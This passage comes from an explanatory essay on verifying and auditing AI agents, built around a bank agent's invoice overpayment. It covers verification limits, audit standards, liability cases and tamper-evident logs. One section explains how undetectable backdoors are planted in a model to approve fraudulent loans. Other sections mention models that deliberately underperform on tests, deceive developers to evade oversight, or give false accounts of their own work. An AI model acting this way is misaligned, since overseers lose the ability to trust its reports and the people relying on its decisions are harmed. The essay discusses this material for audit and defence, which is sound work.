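The proof shows that a perfect checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. Suppose the checker tests whether a program pays every invoice correctly. Take any program X and write a new program that runs X, ignores the result, and then pays every invoice correctly. The new program pays correctly exactly when X finishes, because if X runs forever, the new program never reaches the payments. Checking the new program would therefore reveal whether X finishes.

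Rice's theorem covers programs with no limit on time or memory. But a fixed network with a bounded input has finitely many possible inputs, and each forward pass takes a known number of steps. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to deployed language models. An agent that can store notes in outside files and work indefinitely comes closer to the programs the theorem covers, though a cap on steps and storage makes it finite again.

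Someone could in principle try every input, but with 50,000 different tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens there are about 10^4,699 of them. Verification software therefore reasons about many inputs together. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

For a given input to the network, each unit is either on (the unit's own input is positive) or off. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and checking a simple property is easy. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations of on and off. Katz and colleagues show that deciding whether any input violates even a simple property is NP-complete. If we are given an input that violates the property, we can easily confirm this by running the network on it. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can quickly find a violation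 or rule one out in every case.

The problem is hard in the worst case, but Reluplex often did far better. It tracks the range of values each unit can take, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to. After it had considered both cases for about 10 percent of the units, the ranges often settled whether the others were on or off.

### From 300 units to 138 million weights

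Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests can't rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and they got no answer for the other four. They also found an input on which one network gave inconsistent advice, confirming a fault that had appeared in simulations.

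Verifying these networks is now a standard exercise, and the 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. No tool solved every problem. The table lists some of the networks and properties in the contest.

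| Network | Weights | Numbers in the input | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is sensible throughout a range of encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Picture shows an obstacle at about the requested distance |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Label stays the same if one or more pixels change |

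The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image generators have only five inputs, so a tool can divide the input range into small pieces and check each one separately. The vision transformers use the same basic design as language models, and the researchers who supplied them had to shrink them to two or three layers. These transformers label only about 60 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Llama-3.1-70B, which G. and Lindsey tested with planted text, has about 900,000 times as many weights as they do. None of the 2026 problems involved a model that writes text.

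Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they may lose accuracy. The contest included a classifier trained in this way to withstand moderate changes to every pixel. It labelled 57 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35 percent that the label was correct and would not change under such alterations.

### Three million clean invoices

If a proof is out of reach, the bank can test the agent on n invoices. Suppose it makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95 percent standard, a clean run rules out any rate that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is where

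(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

So even after a hundred clean tests, the failure rate could be as high as 3 percent. To claim a rate below one in a million, the bank needs about three million clean tests. At 2,000 invoices a day, that would take more than four years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million tests.

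The tests also have to resemble real use. The bank would learn much less from three million rewordings of the same 3,000 invoices than from three million separate invoices. Somebody has to check the results, and if the checkers notice only half of the mistakes, the bound doubles to 6/n. When the developer updates the model, the bank has to start again unless it can show that the update doesn't affect payments.

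Even a well-founded bound on the failure rate can stop holding when the agent's use changes. Suppose the agent fails on one invoice in a million, and all the failures involve foreign currency. If one invoice in 1,000 was in foreign currency during testing, the agent fails on one in 1,000 of those. The bank then buys a foreign company, and 20 percent of the bank's invoices are now in foreign currency. The overall failure rate rises to one in 5,000, or 200 times what it was, even though the agent hasn't changed.

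The 3/n bound gives no protection against a fraudster, however many ordinary invoices the bank has tested, because he doesn't choose invoices at random. An input that would appear once in a billion ordinary invoices does almost no harm until he finds it and sends it repeatedly.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal turns these difficulties into a trilemma, claiming that a test that certifies AI systems as aligned can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. An aligned system is one that meets some stated standard of good behaviour on every possible input. The test is sound if it never passes a misaligned system, complete if it never fails an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

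The first of Agarwal's two theorems is that a sound and complete certifier can't be tractable if P ≠ NP and the certifier must handle every ReLU network, including those that encode very hard problems. This follows from the work of Katz and colleagues. If the certifier must also handle programs with unlimited time and memory, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete one altogether. These results hold for a certifier that must handle all networks, but the bank needs one for a single network, which may be among the easier cases.

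The second theorem is that a sound and tractable certifier can't be complete. A fast certifier can try only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same answers on all of them although only one is aligned. The certifier has to treat both alike, so it either passes the misaligned one or fails the aligned one. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give identical answers unless a test falls between those values. After n tests, the untested gaps can force a sound certifier to reject every aligned system whose threshold lies in some interval of width at least

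1 / (2(n + 1))

This argument works against an examiner who can only submit inputs and read answers. An examiner with access to the system's internals can see that θ is 0.04 and pass the system without running any tests. Agarwal's definition gives the certifier the system itself, so the second theorem doesn't follow as stated.

Agarwal's experiment shows how a certifier can go beyond individual tests. It used a method that calculates the range of values each unit can take as the input varies over a whole region. For a network with 32 hidden units, the method proved a safety property over 49 percent of the region where it was supposed to hold, which contains infinitely many points. When the method was applied to 64 percent or more of the region, the result was inconclusive. The network was only 95 percent accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may not have held over the whole region.

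The guarantees that Agarwal says remain possible don't depend on the second theorem. If long running times are acceptable, exact solvers can check small components, such as the controller in a machine. A faster method can prove a property for a limited range of inputs, but the bank then has to show that real invoices stay within that range. Or the bank can rely on tests and accept a small probability of passing a bad system. Agarwal asks anyone who makes a safety claim to state which of the three requirements they have relaxed, what the guarantee still covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts this as a description of results on an internal set of prompts, but the figure doesn't bound the model's behavior on other prompts.

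### Who supervises the supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a certificate can still hold after a system modifies itself. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its successor will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because keeping the same safety status is a property that some programs have and others lack.

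The proof requires the rule to turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, which seems reasonable. It also requires programs that behave identically to have successors that behave identically. Neural networks often won't meet this second condition, because two networks with different weights can give the same answers, and further training can change them in different ways. The proof therefore doesn't cover such networks, though that hardly makes their updates easier to certify.

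Gumbau Mezquita also warns that a new version may be acting before anyone has finished checking it. The bank can avoid this by running the old version until the new one has passed, but this delays the update.

The bank might instead ask a second AI system to supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor less capable than the agent will have blind spots, while one that is equally general will need its own supervisor. However many supervisors the bank adds, nobody has certified the top one. His theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself. The bank can prevent this by freezing the supervisor's weights, though a frozen supervisor can still be wrong.

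His dilemma is less serious if the supervisor checks each action instead of trying to predict everything the agent might do. Comparing a payment with the purchase order takes a few lines of code, however the agent arrived at the amount. Gumbau Mezquita considers a similar arrangement, in which the agent must attach a proof of safety to every action and a simple program checks the proof. He objects that the agent then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long, but that seems a small loss for a payments department.

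In practice, verification software can contain bugs too. In the 2026 contest, a prototype called Agate gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. When a program reported a violation, the organisers could check it themselves by running the network on the proposed counterexample. They also included some problems with known answers.

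A claim that no violation exists is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like the tools to produce a proof with each such claim, so that a separate program could check the proof. The bank would still have to trust that program, but it could be short enough for people to read. Rounding would still be a problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds its results. A case very close to the limit can therefore come out differently on two machines.

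### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which, unlike those so far, someone is trying to deceive the examiner. A bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the bank approves them.

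One of their methods can add a backdoor to any model. It uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its decision if it finds a valid signature in an application's insignificant digits. Without the key, finding even one application on which the altered model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature. The bank could test millions of applications without finding one, though someone who examined the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures.

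A second method withstands even that examination, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain simple kinds of model, such as networks with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To detect the tampering, an examiner with all the weights and training data would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient algorithm.

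This gives the trilemma a firmer basis than Agarwal's second theorem does, because it applies to examiners who can read the weights. Suppose an efficient and sound certifier checked that no slight change to an application could reverse the decision. It would have to reject every model with such a backdoor. If it regularly passed honestly trained models, an examiner could use its verdicts to distinguish the two kinds, which the proof rules out. So it would have to reject almost all honestly trained models too, even if they were perfectly robust. The conclusion depends on the cryptographic assumption and holds only for training methods that allow this kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove it for large language models.

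Kaneko (2026) sets a limit on such attacks in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the attacker can influence training only through the labels on examples, such as "trigger" or "not a trigger". If training on those examples installs the hidden rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. A rule too hard to learn from examples can't get into the model this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and may not have any before the first fraud. The result also doesn't apply to a company that controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly.

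The bank can reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company carried out the training as agreed. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and they don't help if the bank relies on the company to design the training. The bank could also add random noise to each application before the model reads it, which may destroy the hidden signal. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the hidden changes are. Training the model a little more may not help, because the company can build the signature backdoor to survive it.

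### How much of a guarantee does an audit need?

Hyperdimensional's essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* predicts that rules demanding perfect explainability from neural networks will age badly. It argues that networks may become very predictable without ever having an explanation that people can follow. An auditor could agree and still do useful work, since an audit opinion gives a stated level of assurance and need not be a proof.

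The bank can get a strong guarantee about the agent's payments without proving anything about the network, by having ordinary software block any payment that differs from an approved purchase order. Programmers could prove that this small program works, and it would have blocked the 9,400-pound payment whatever the agent had output. But the program checks only what someone thought to include. If it doesn't also check for duplicates, the agent could pay the correct 940 pounds twice.

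Monitoring can catch some of what the rule misses, because it checks the invoices the agent is handling now. Suppose the foreign invoices have raised the failure rate to one in 5,000. At 2,000 invoices a day, the agent makes a mistake every two and a half days. If staff check a random tenth of the payments, they'll take 25 days on average to find the first mistake, by which time the agent will have made about ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the payments and whether the bank can get the money back.

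A probabilistic claim is also easier to accept when the loss is limited. If fewer than one payment in a million goes wrong and no mistake can cost more than 10,000 pounds, the expected loss is less than a penny per payment. Nobody can do this calculation for an agent that advises customers by email, because nobody can say in advance how much the worst email would cost.

The argument that an audit can do without proof is therefore convincing for payments with a fixed limit and a purchase order to check them against, but much less so for the loan model with a backdoor. Random checks might never include an altered application, and the altered digits would look normal even if they did. The lender may not notice until the borrowers have defaulted and the money is gone.

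## What does an audit require, and how far can it rely on the system's own word?

An audit opinion is based on evidence, so the bank needs to know how much evidence is enough and whether the agent's own account can count as part of it. "Audit-grade" has no official definition, but accountants have written down most of what the term could reasonably mean.

### What counts as enough evidence

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the main international standard for examining anything other than a company's past accounts. Accountants call such an examination an assurance engagement, though most people would call it an audit. An auditor could use the standard to examine the bank's agent.

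An auditor first needs criteria, the benchmarks against which she judges, such as "Every payment matches an approved invoice." Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the people who use her report must have access to them. "The agent behaves responsibly" would not be a suitable criterion, because two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

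"The agent paid what it intended to pay" has the same weakness, because the intended output might be the most likely amount, the whole distribution or nothing definite. The auditor could tighten it to "each token of the amount was the most likely one at that point" and check this against saved probabilities. But that criterion matters little to anyone who relies on the bank's payments, because an agent that was firmly set to pay 9,400 pounds would meet it even if that was the wrong amount.

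The auditor must be independent of the bank. She must judge the quantity of her evidence (its sufficiency) and its quality (its appropriateness). A thousand notes by the agent about its own work would be a lot of evidence, but of poor quality. She must weigh evidence that contradicts the bank's claims as well as evidence that supports them. Her file must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what she did and found.

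She then has to decide which errors are material, meaning large or serious enough to matter to the report's users. The bank pays out about 470 million pounds in 250 working days, based on 2,000 invoices a day averaging 940 pounds. An overpayment of 8,460 pounds is less than 0.002 percent of that total and would hardly affect anyone's view of the accounts. It could still be material in an examination of the agent's controls, since one wrong payment may show that nothing stops wrong payments below 10,000 pounds.

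The standard sets two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "The agent's payments matched approved invoices in all material respects." For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts more risk and reports only whether she noticed anything that suggests a material error. Her report must warn readers that limited assurance is substantially lower. If she can't get the evidence she needs, she has to qualify her opinion, decline to give one or withdraw.

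Auditors of accounts often break down the risk of a wrong opinion like this:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the organisation's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. If the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent and estimates inherent risk at 50 percent and control risk at 20 percent, she can accept a detection risk of 50 percent, because 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. If a material error means that at least 1 percent of payments are wrong, a random sample of 69 payments with no errors is enough, because the chance of such a sample missing a material error is at most 0.99^69, or just under 50 percent.

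Now suppose she learns that the bank's only check was to ask the agent whether it had paid the right amount. If she gives the agent's answer no weight, control risk rises to 100 percent, detection risk has to fall to 10 percent, and she needs to check 230 payments, 161 more than before. Auditors seldom have such exact figures for these risks, but the example shows how much more checking an auditor has to do without relying on the system's word.

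### When managers give their word

ISA 580, the international auditing standard on written representations, limits how far auditors can rely on what their clients tell them. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018) is the Irish version. Written representations are statements from a company's management that confirm something or support other evidence. Auditors must obtain these statements, but the statements are never sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. Even a reliable one doesn't reduce the other evidence the auditor must collect.

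Auditors ask managers for written statements because some things are hard to establish otherwise. An auditor can check every document she receives and still not know whether the company kept others back, so its managers have to state that they have provided everything relevant. Putting this in writing may make them consider it more carefully, and a refusal is a warning sign. If they won't confirm that they have met their basic responsibilities, or if the auditor doubts their integrity too much to rely on their confirmation, she must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

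The rule also covers intentions. The value that a company puts on a bond may depend on whether it intends to sell the bond or hold it until repayment, and an auditor cannot tell which by examining the bond. She can consider whether the managers have carried out their past stated intentions, what reasons they give, whether they can do what they plan, and whether anything else she has found contradicts them. She may need a statement from the managers to reach a conclusion, but she still needs this other evidence to support the statement.

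### "I meant to pay 940"

The agent isn't part of the bank's management, so its reply to the clerk isn't a written representation. An auditor could still treat the reply as an answer to a question and apply the same checks to it.

Blandfort and Pawar found that models in general have a poor record of doing what they predict they will do. The bank could build a record for this agent by having it write down each amount before it pays. The agent can give reasons, but a model can also make reasons up. It was able to pay either amount without a signature, so its abilities don't show which one it intended. The auditor therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as the model's text, the purchase order and any saved probabilities. If the probabilities show 90 percent on "940" and an unlucky draw of "9", the agent's reply was right, but the auditor would have reached the same conclusion without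 asking it.

Only half of the rule on representations therefore applies to models. A model's word, like a manager's, is not enough on its own, but the auditor doesn't have to obtain it. Managers know whether they have withheld documents, and they can be punished for lying about it. In Britain, anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads a company's auditor in this way commits a crime. A model may not know whether it has withheld anything, and nobody can prosecute it.

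A manager can't fix this by signing the agent's statement herself. The IAASB's standard requires the auditor to consider whether the people making a representation are likely to be well informed about the matter. A finance director who signs "The agent meant to pay 940" on the strength of the agent's reply knows no more than the clerk does. Managers may consult specialists before they sign, and an engineer who had examined the saved activations could give the director's statement some basis. The director can more safely confirm that the bank has handed over all its logs, hasn't altered them and has disclosed every overpayment it knows about.

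If a manager's statement conflicts with other evidence and the auditor can't resolve the conflict, she has to reconsider how far she can trust the manager's other statements. The same caution should apply to the agent, with wider effects, because agents often write notes as they work, such as "checked against purchase order", and a bank may keep these notes as its records. If the agent's account of the 9,400 pounds proves false, the auditor has reason to doubt its notes on the other half a million payments that year.

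### Who has to answer for the payment?

*Follow the Norm* uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Bovens calls those who judge an actor's conduct the forum. For the overpayment, the forum could be the bank's board, its regulator or a court. The agent can produce an explanation, but accountability also requires someone to face consequences, and only people and companies can do that.

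In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they know how it will behave and can control it. If a machine learns, its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do, so in his view we can't justly hold them responsible for it. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that society would face harms for which nobody is responsible on any traditional account.

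The argument is too quick, because people can be responsible for a risk even when they can't predict the particular act. A bank that lets an agent pay invoices of up to 10,000 pounds without checks can't predict which payment will go wrong, but it can predict that one eventually will. Hilbert makes liability depend on this kind of foresight.

Courts and tribunals have also assigned liability without asking what a machine intended. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger booking flights after his grandmother's death that he could claim the bereavement fare later, but a page on the airline's website said he couldn't. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It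 awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal was able to decide the case even though the airline had given it no information about what kind of chatbot it used.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it depended on the company's lack of care. If a company took every reasonable precaution and its chatbot still misled someone, the gap could reopen. Lawmakers can close it by making companies liable without fault, as many countries do for defective products. This settles who pays, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, so Matthias's moral point still holds in these cases.

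Some legal questions do depend on a state of mind. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the seller knew the buyers were making a mistake. The court considered what the programmer had known and didn't look for knowledge in the software. This approach is harder to apply to a language model, because the trading software followed fixed rules that its programmer had written, whereas nobody at the bank or the developer wrote a rule that produced 9,400.

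Several companies may also have contributed to the same mistake. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) propose spreading accountability along the supply chain, so that each company answers for its own contribution and gives the next one documents, test results and contractual promises to rely on. If the harness multiplied the amount by ten, its maker would be responsible. If the model misread a clear invoice, the bank might have a claim against the model's developer, depending on what the developer had promised.

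They warn against making people responsible for systems they can't really control. In their example, a therapist supervises many chatbots and gets the blame when one fails. The bank could do the same to its clerk by having her approve all 2,000 daily payments, which would give her about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. They also think sufficiently autonomous agents will need to be held accountable, much as users are. It's hard to see how holding an agent accountable would satisfy Bovens's definition until the agent has something to lose.

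### Reasons as evidence

*Follow the Norm* tested what a model's stated reasons can reveal to an auditor even if they don't describe how the model reached its decision. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on either everyday moral rules collected from Reddit or reversed versions of those rules. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether an assistant in a personnel department should reveal that favouritism had decided an appointment.

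Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the answers by the kind of reason given, without knowing which version of the model produced each one. Safety rules were the reason given in 40 percent of the original Llama model's answers, and moral principles in another 40 percent. After training on the reversed rules, 85 percent of the model's answers gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation. Each percentage comes from only about 20 answers, but the difference is large. An auditor who read the reasons could have noticed that something had changed.

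But the auditor couldn't have told what had changed, because the deployer's instructions affected the model's answers as much as its training did. When the instructions favoured honesty and fairness, even the model trained on reversed rules cited moral principles in every sampled answer. With the opposite instructions, the original model gave self-interested reasons 85 percent of the time. A company could therefore use instructions to make a badly trained model sound principled during an audit.

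The models trained on reversed rules also stated their reasons most explicitly and consistently, although the two AI judges that scored this agreed only moderately. The researchers note that a clear, consistent defence of a harmful act is harder to challenge than a muddled one. This is a serious problem for a method in which the forum judges the account it receives.

Geßler argues in a working paper that accountability can't reliably come from model-centred techniques alone, because explanations and later checks assign responsibility after the harm. He would instead build verification, records of where information came from and the option to make no decision into the software around the model. For the bank, this could mean checking each amount against a purchase order, recording the source of every figure and holding the payment for a person to review when the check fails.

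Geßler deliberately gives no technical details, so his proposal is hard to test. He also calls language model outputs non-reproducible, which is too strong, because investigators with the right records can often repeat an output. But he is right about the invoice, since the purchase-order check would have stopped the payment.

It is less clear that his approach would be enough for a refused loan, where the applicant wants reasons and there is no purchase order to check. If the letter gives low income as the reason, but her income is high enough under the lender's own rules, the lender should reverse the decision, whether or not income was the real cause. Here it makes sense to judge the reason as offered. But the letter might give a good reason that had no effect on the decision, while the model actually responded to her name or postcode. A forum that looked only at the letter would approve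 the refusal and miss the discrimination. To find it, someone would have to change the name or postcode and run the model again.

### What the law asks for

None of the main new rules clearly requires a company to establish what happened inside a model when it produced a particular output. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to record events automatically while they run, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't specify what each log entry must contain. Providers and the organisations that use the systems generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

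The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them in ways they consider harmful. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender might satisfy this by explaining that a model scored the application, an employee confirmed the result, and income and existing debts counted most. To say accurately what counted most, the lender has to know which facts affected the result, and it would be unwise to rely on the model's own letter for that.

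Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably don't apply to the bank's agent. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as the lender's credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so borrowers may get little from it before December 2027.

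Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 calculations. From 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and have outsiders audit whether they comply. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

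According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the technology industry association TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor replied that specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. That reply addresses auditors' competence but not TechNet's complaint about the criteria they would use. Each developer also writes its own framework, so an auditor might find full compliance with a weak one.

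One part of the Illinois law does seem to concern a model's purposes. A developer must report an incident if its model, outside a controlled test, uses deception against the developer to evade oversight in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm. Deception usually implies an intention to mislead, so the developer may have to judge more than whether the model's text was false. It doesn't need proof, though, because the 72-hour deadline starts once it knows enough to reasonably believe that the incident occurred.

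From January 2027, the law also prohibits developers from making material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Penalties under the law can reach $3 million per violation. This will give auditors somewhat more reason to trust statements from a developer's managers.

California lawmakers have considered regulating AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed requiring them to enrol in a state register and giving people a way to report misconduct. A register can help a bank find out who is auditing its supplier, but enrolment alone wouldn't show that the auditor was any good.

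The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026, commits the companies to controls that ensure their technology "behaves as intended". "Intended" here refers to what the company intended, not to any state of the model. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, outside auditors or evaluators will assess whether the companies' controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. An auditor could therefore give a favourable opinion without knowing why a model produced any of its outputs.

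The accord is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies have agreed to meet and develop standards. Until those standards exist, two auditors could examine similar controls against different criteria, and their conclusions would be hard to compare. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the fair question of who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

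### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for grading these audits. It calls for independent auditors to examine the leading AI companies as a whole, including systems that the companies use only internally. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit supports. The table gives the paper's January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

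| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs, written reasoning and token scores from several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents, staff across the company | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
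| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and tamper-evident logs as well, with surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments beginning soon, and Brundage and colleagues call the dates uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars and an AAL-2 audit a million or more.

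At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements, and the authors concede that some other fields wouldn't call the result an audit. At AAL-2, auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one that customers use. AAL-2 is much closer to the rule on written representations, under which a statement can support the evidence but can't replace it.

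Auditors' independence is harder to secure when there are few experts and few clients. Many people who understand these systems own shares in the companies that build them, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and require others on the team to disclose theirs. They also worry about auditors whose future work depends on pleasing the company that pays them. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

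The levels mainly measure protection against a company that misleads its auditors. A model can also give its developer a false account that the developer honestly passes on. AAL-2 covers part of this problem, because auditors would use some access to models' internals to look for ones that deliberately do badly in tests, and so wouldn't have to rely on the model's own account of how hard it had tried.

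Even an AAL-1 audit would give the bank more useful evidence than the agent's reply. An auditor with access to token scores could give the model the same invoice and see how strongly it favoured 9,400. But she would need the exact input and the right version of the model. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes materially, because an opinion can become misleading within days or weeks. If the developer replaced the model in May, an opinion on the April version wouldn't cover a payment the agent made in June.

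## Can the record of what a system did be complete and repeatable?

To rerun the disputed invoice, an auditor needs the model that handled it, everything the model read, and the settings of the surrounding software. Companies often keep much less. An article from ISACA, a professional body for auditors of computer systems, warns that a saved prompt and answer are not an audit trail. In its example, an assistant correctly answers a question about executives' pay for an employee who had no right to the data. The saved exchange looks fine, so to find the fault, the auditor has to know what data the assistant retrieved and whether any software checked the employee's permission.

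### What the bank would have to keep

| Record | In the invoice case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, not just the product name | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Full input | The scanned text as the model received it | Whether the decimal point was already missing |
| System instructions | The bank's standing orders to the agent | Whether someone had recently changed them |
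| Retrieved documents | The purchase order and the supplier's earlier invoices | Where the model could have got 9,400 from |
| Tool calls | The instruction to the payment system, and its reply | Whether the harness altered the amount |
| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature 1 and the number that started the random draws | Whether a rerun can repeat the same draws |
| Human approvals | Who let the agent pay up to 10,000 pounds unchecked, and why | Who accepted the risk |

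Ezell and colleagues asked for most of these records. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, pay more attention to the last row. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank must find out which version was running, with which instructions, and who had approved it, but in many companies these facts are scattered across configuration files, testing software and emails. They propose putting human decisions in the same log as technical events. A manager can record an approval, a statement of fact (such as that the bank has a licence for the data), or a waiver of the usual controls. Each entry names the person responsible and gives a reason.

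They also wrote a small open-source library that adds a log entry when training starts, an evaluation finishes, or a customer sends a request. It links the entries so that later changes to any of them can be detected.

### How linked entries expose a change

The library links entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. It uses SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible codes (about 10^77). Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The code for entry i depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

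h_i = SHA-256(entry_i, h_(i−1))

A much weaker rule shows how this works. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the payment, and keeps the last three digits. If the starting code is 1, a payment of 940 pounds gets the code 947, because 7 × 1 + 940 = 947. Suppose someone later changes the second payment in the log from 9,400 to 940 pounds.

| Entry | Original payment | Original code | Payment after the change | Code the auditor calculates |
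|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 | 947 | 940 | 947 |
| 2 | 9,400 | 029 | 940 | 569 |
| 3 | 310 | 513 | 310 | 293 |

The auditor calculates 569 for the second entry but finds 029 stored beside it. If the forger replaces that code too, the third code no longer matches, so he has to rewrite every code after the change. With this weak rule, he could have changed 9,400 to 8,400 without affecting any code, but SHA-256 prevents that.

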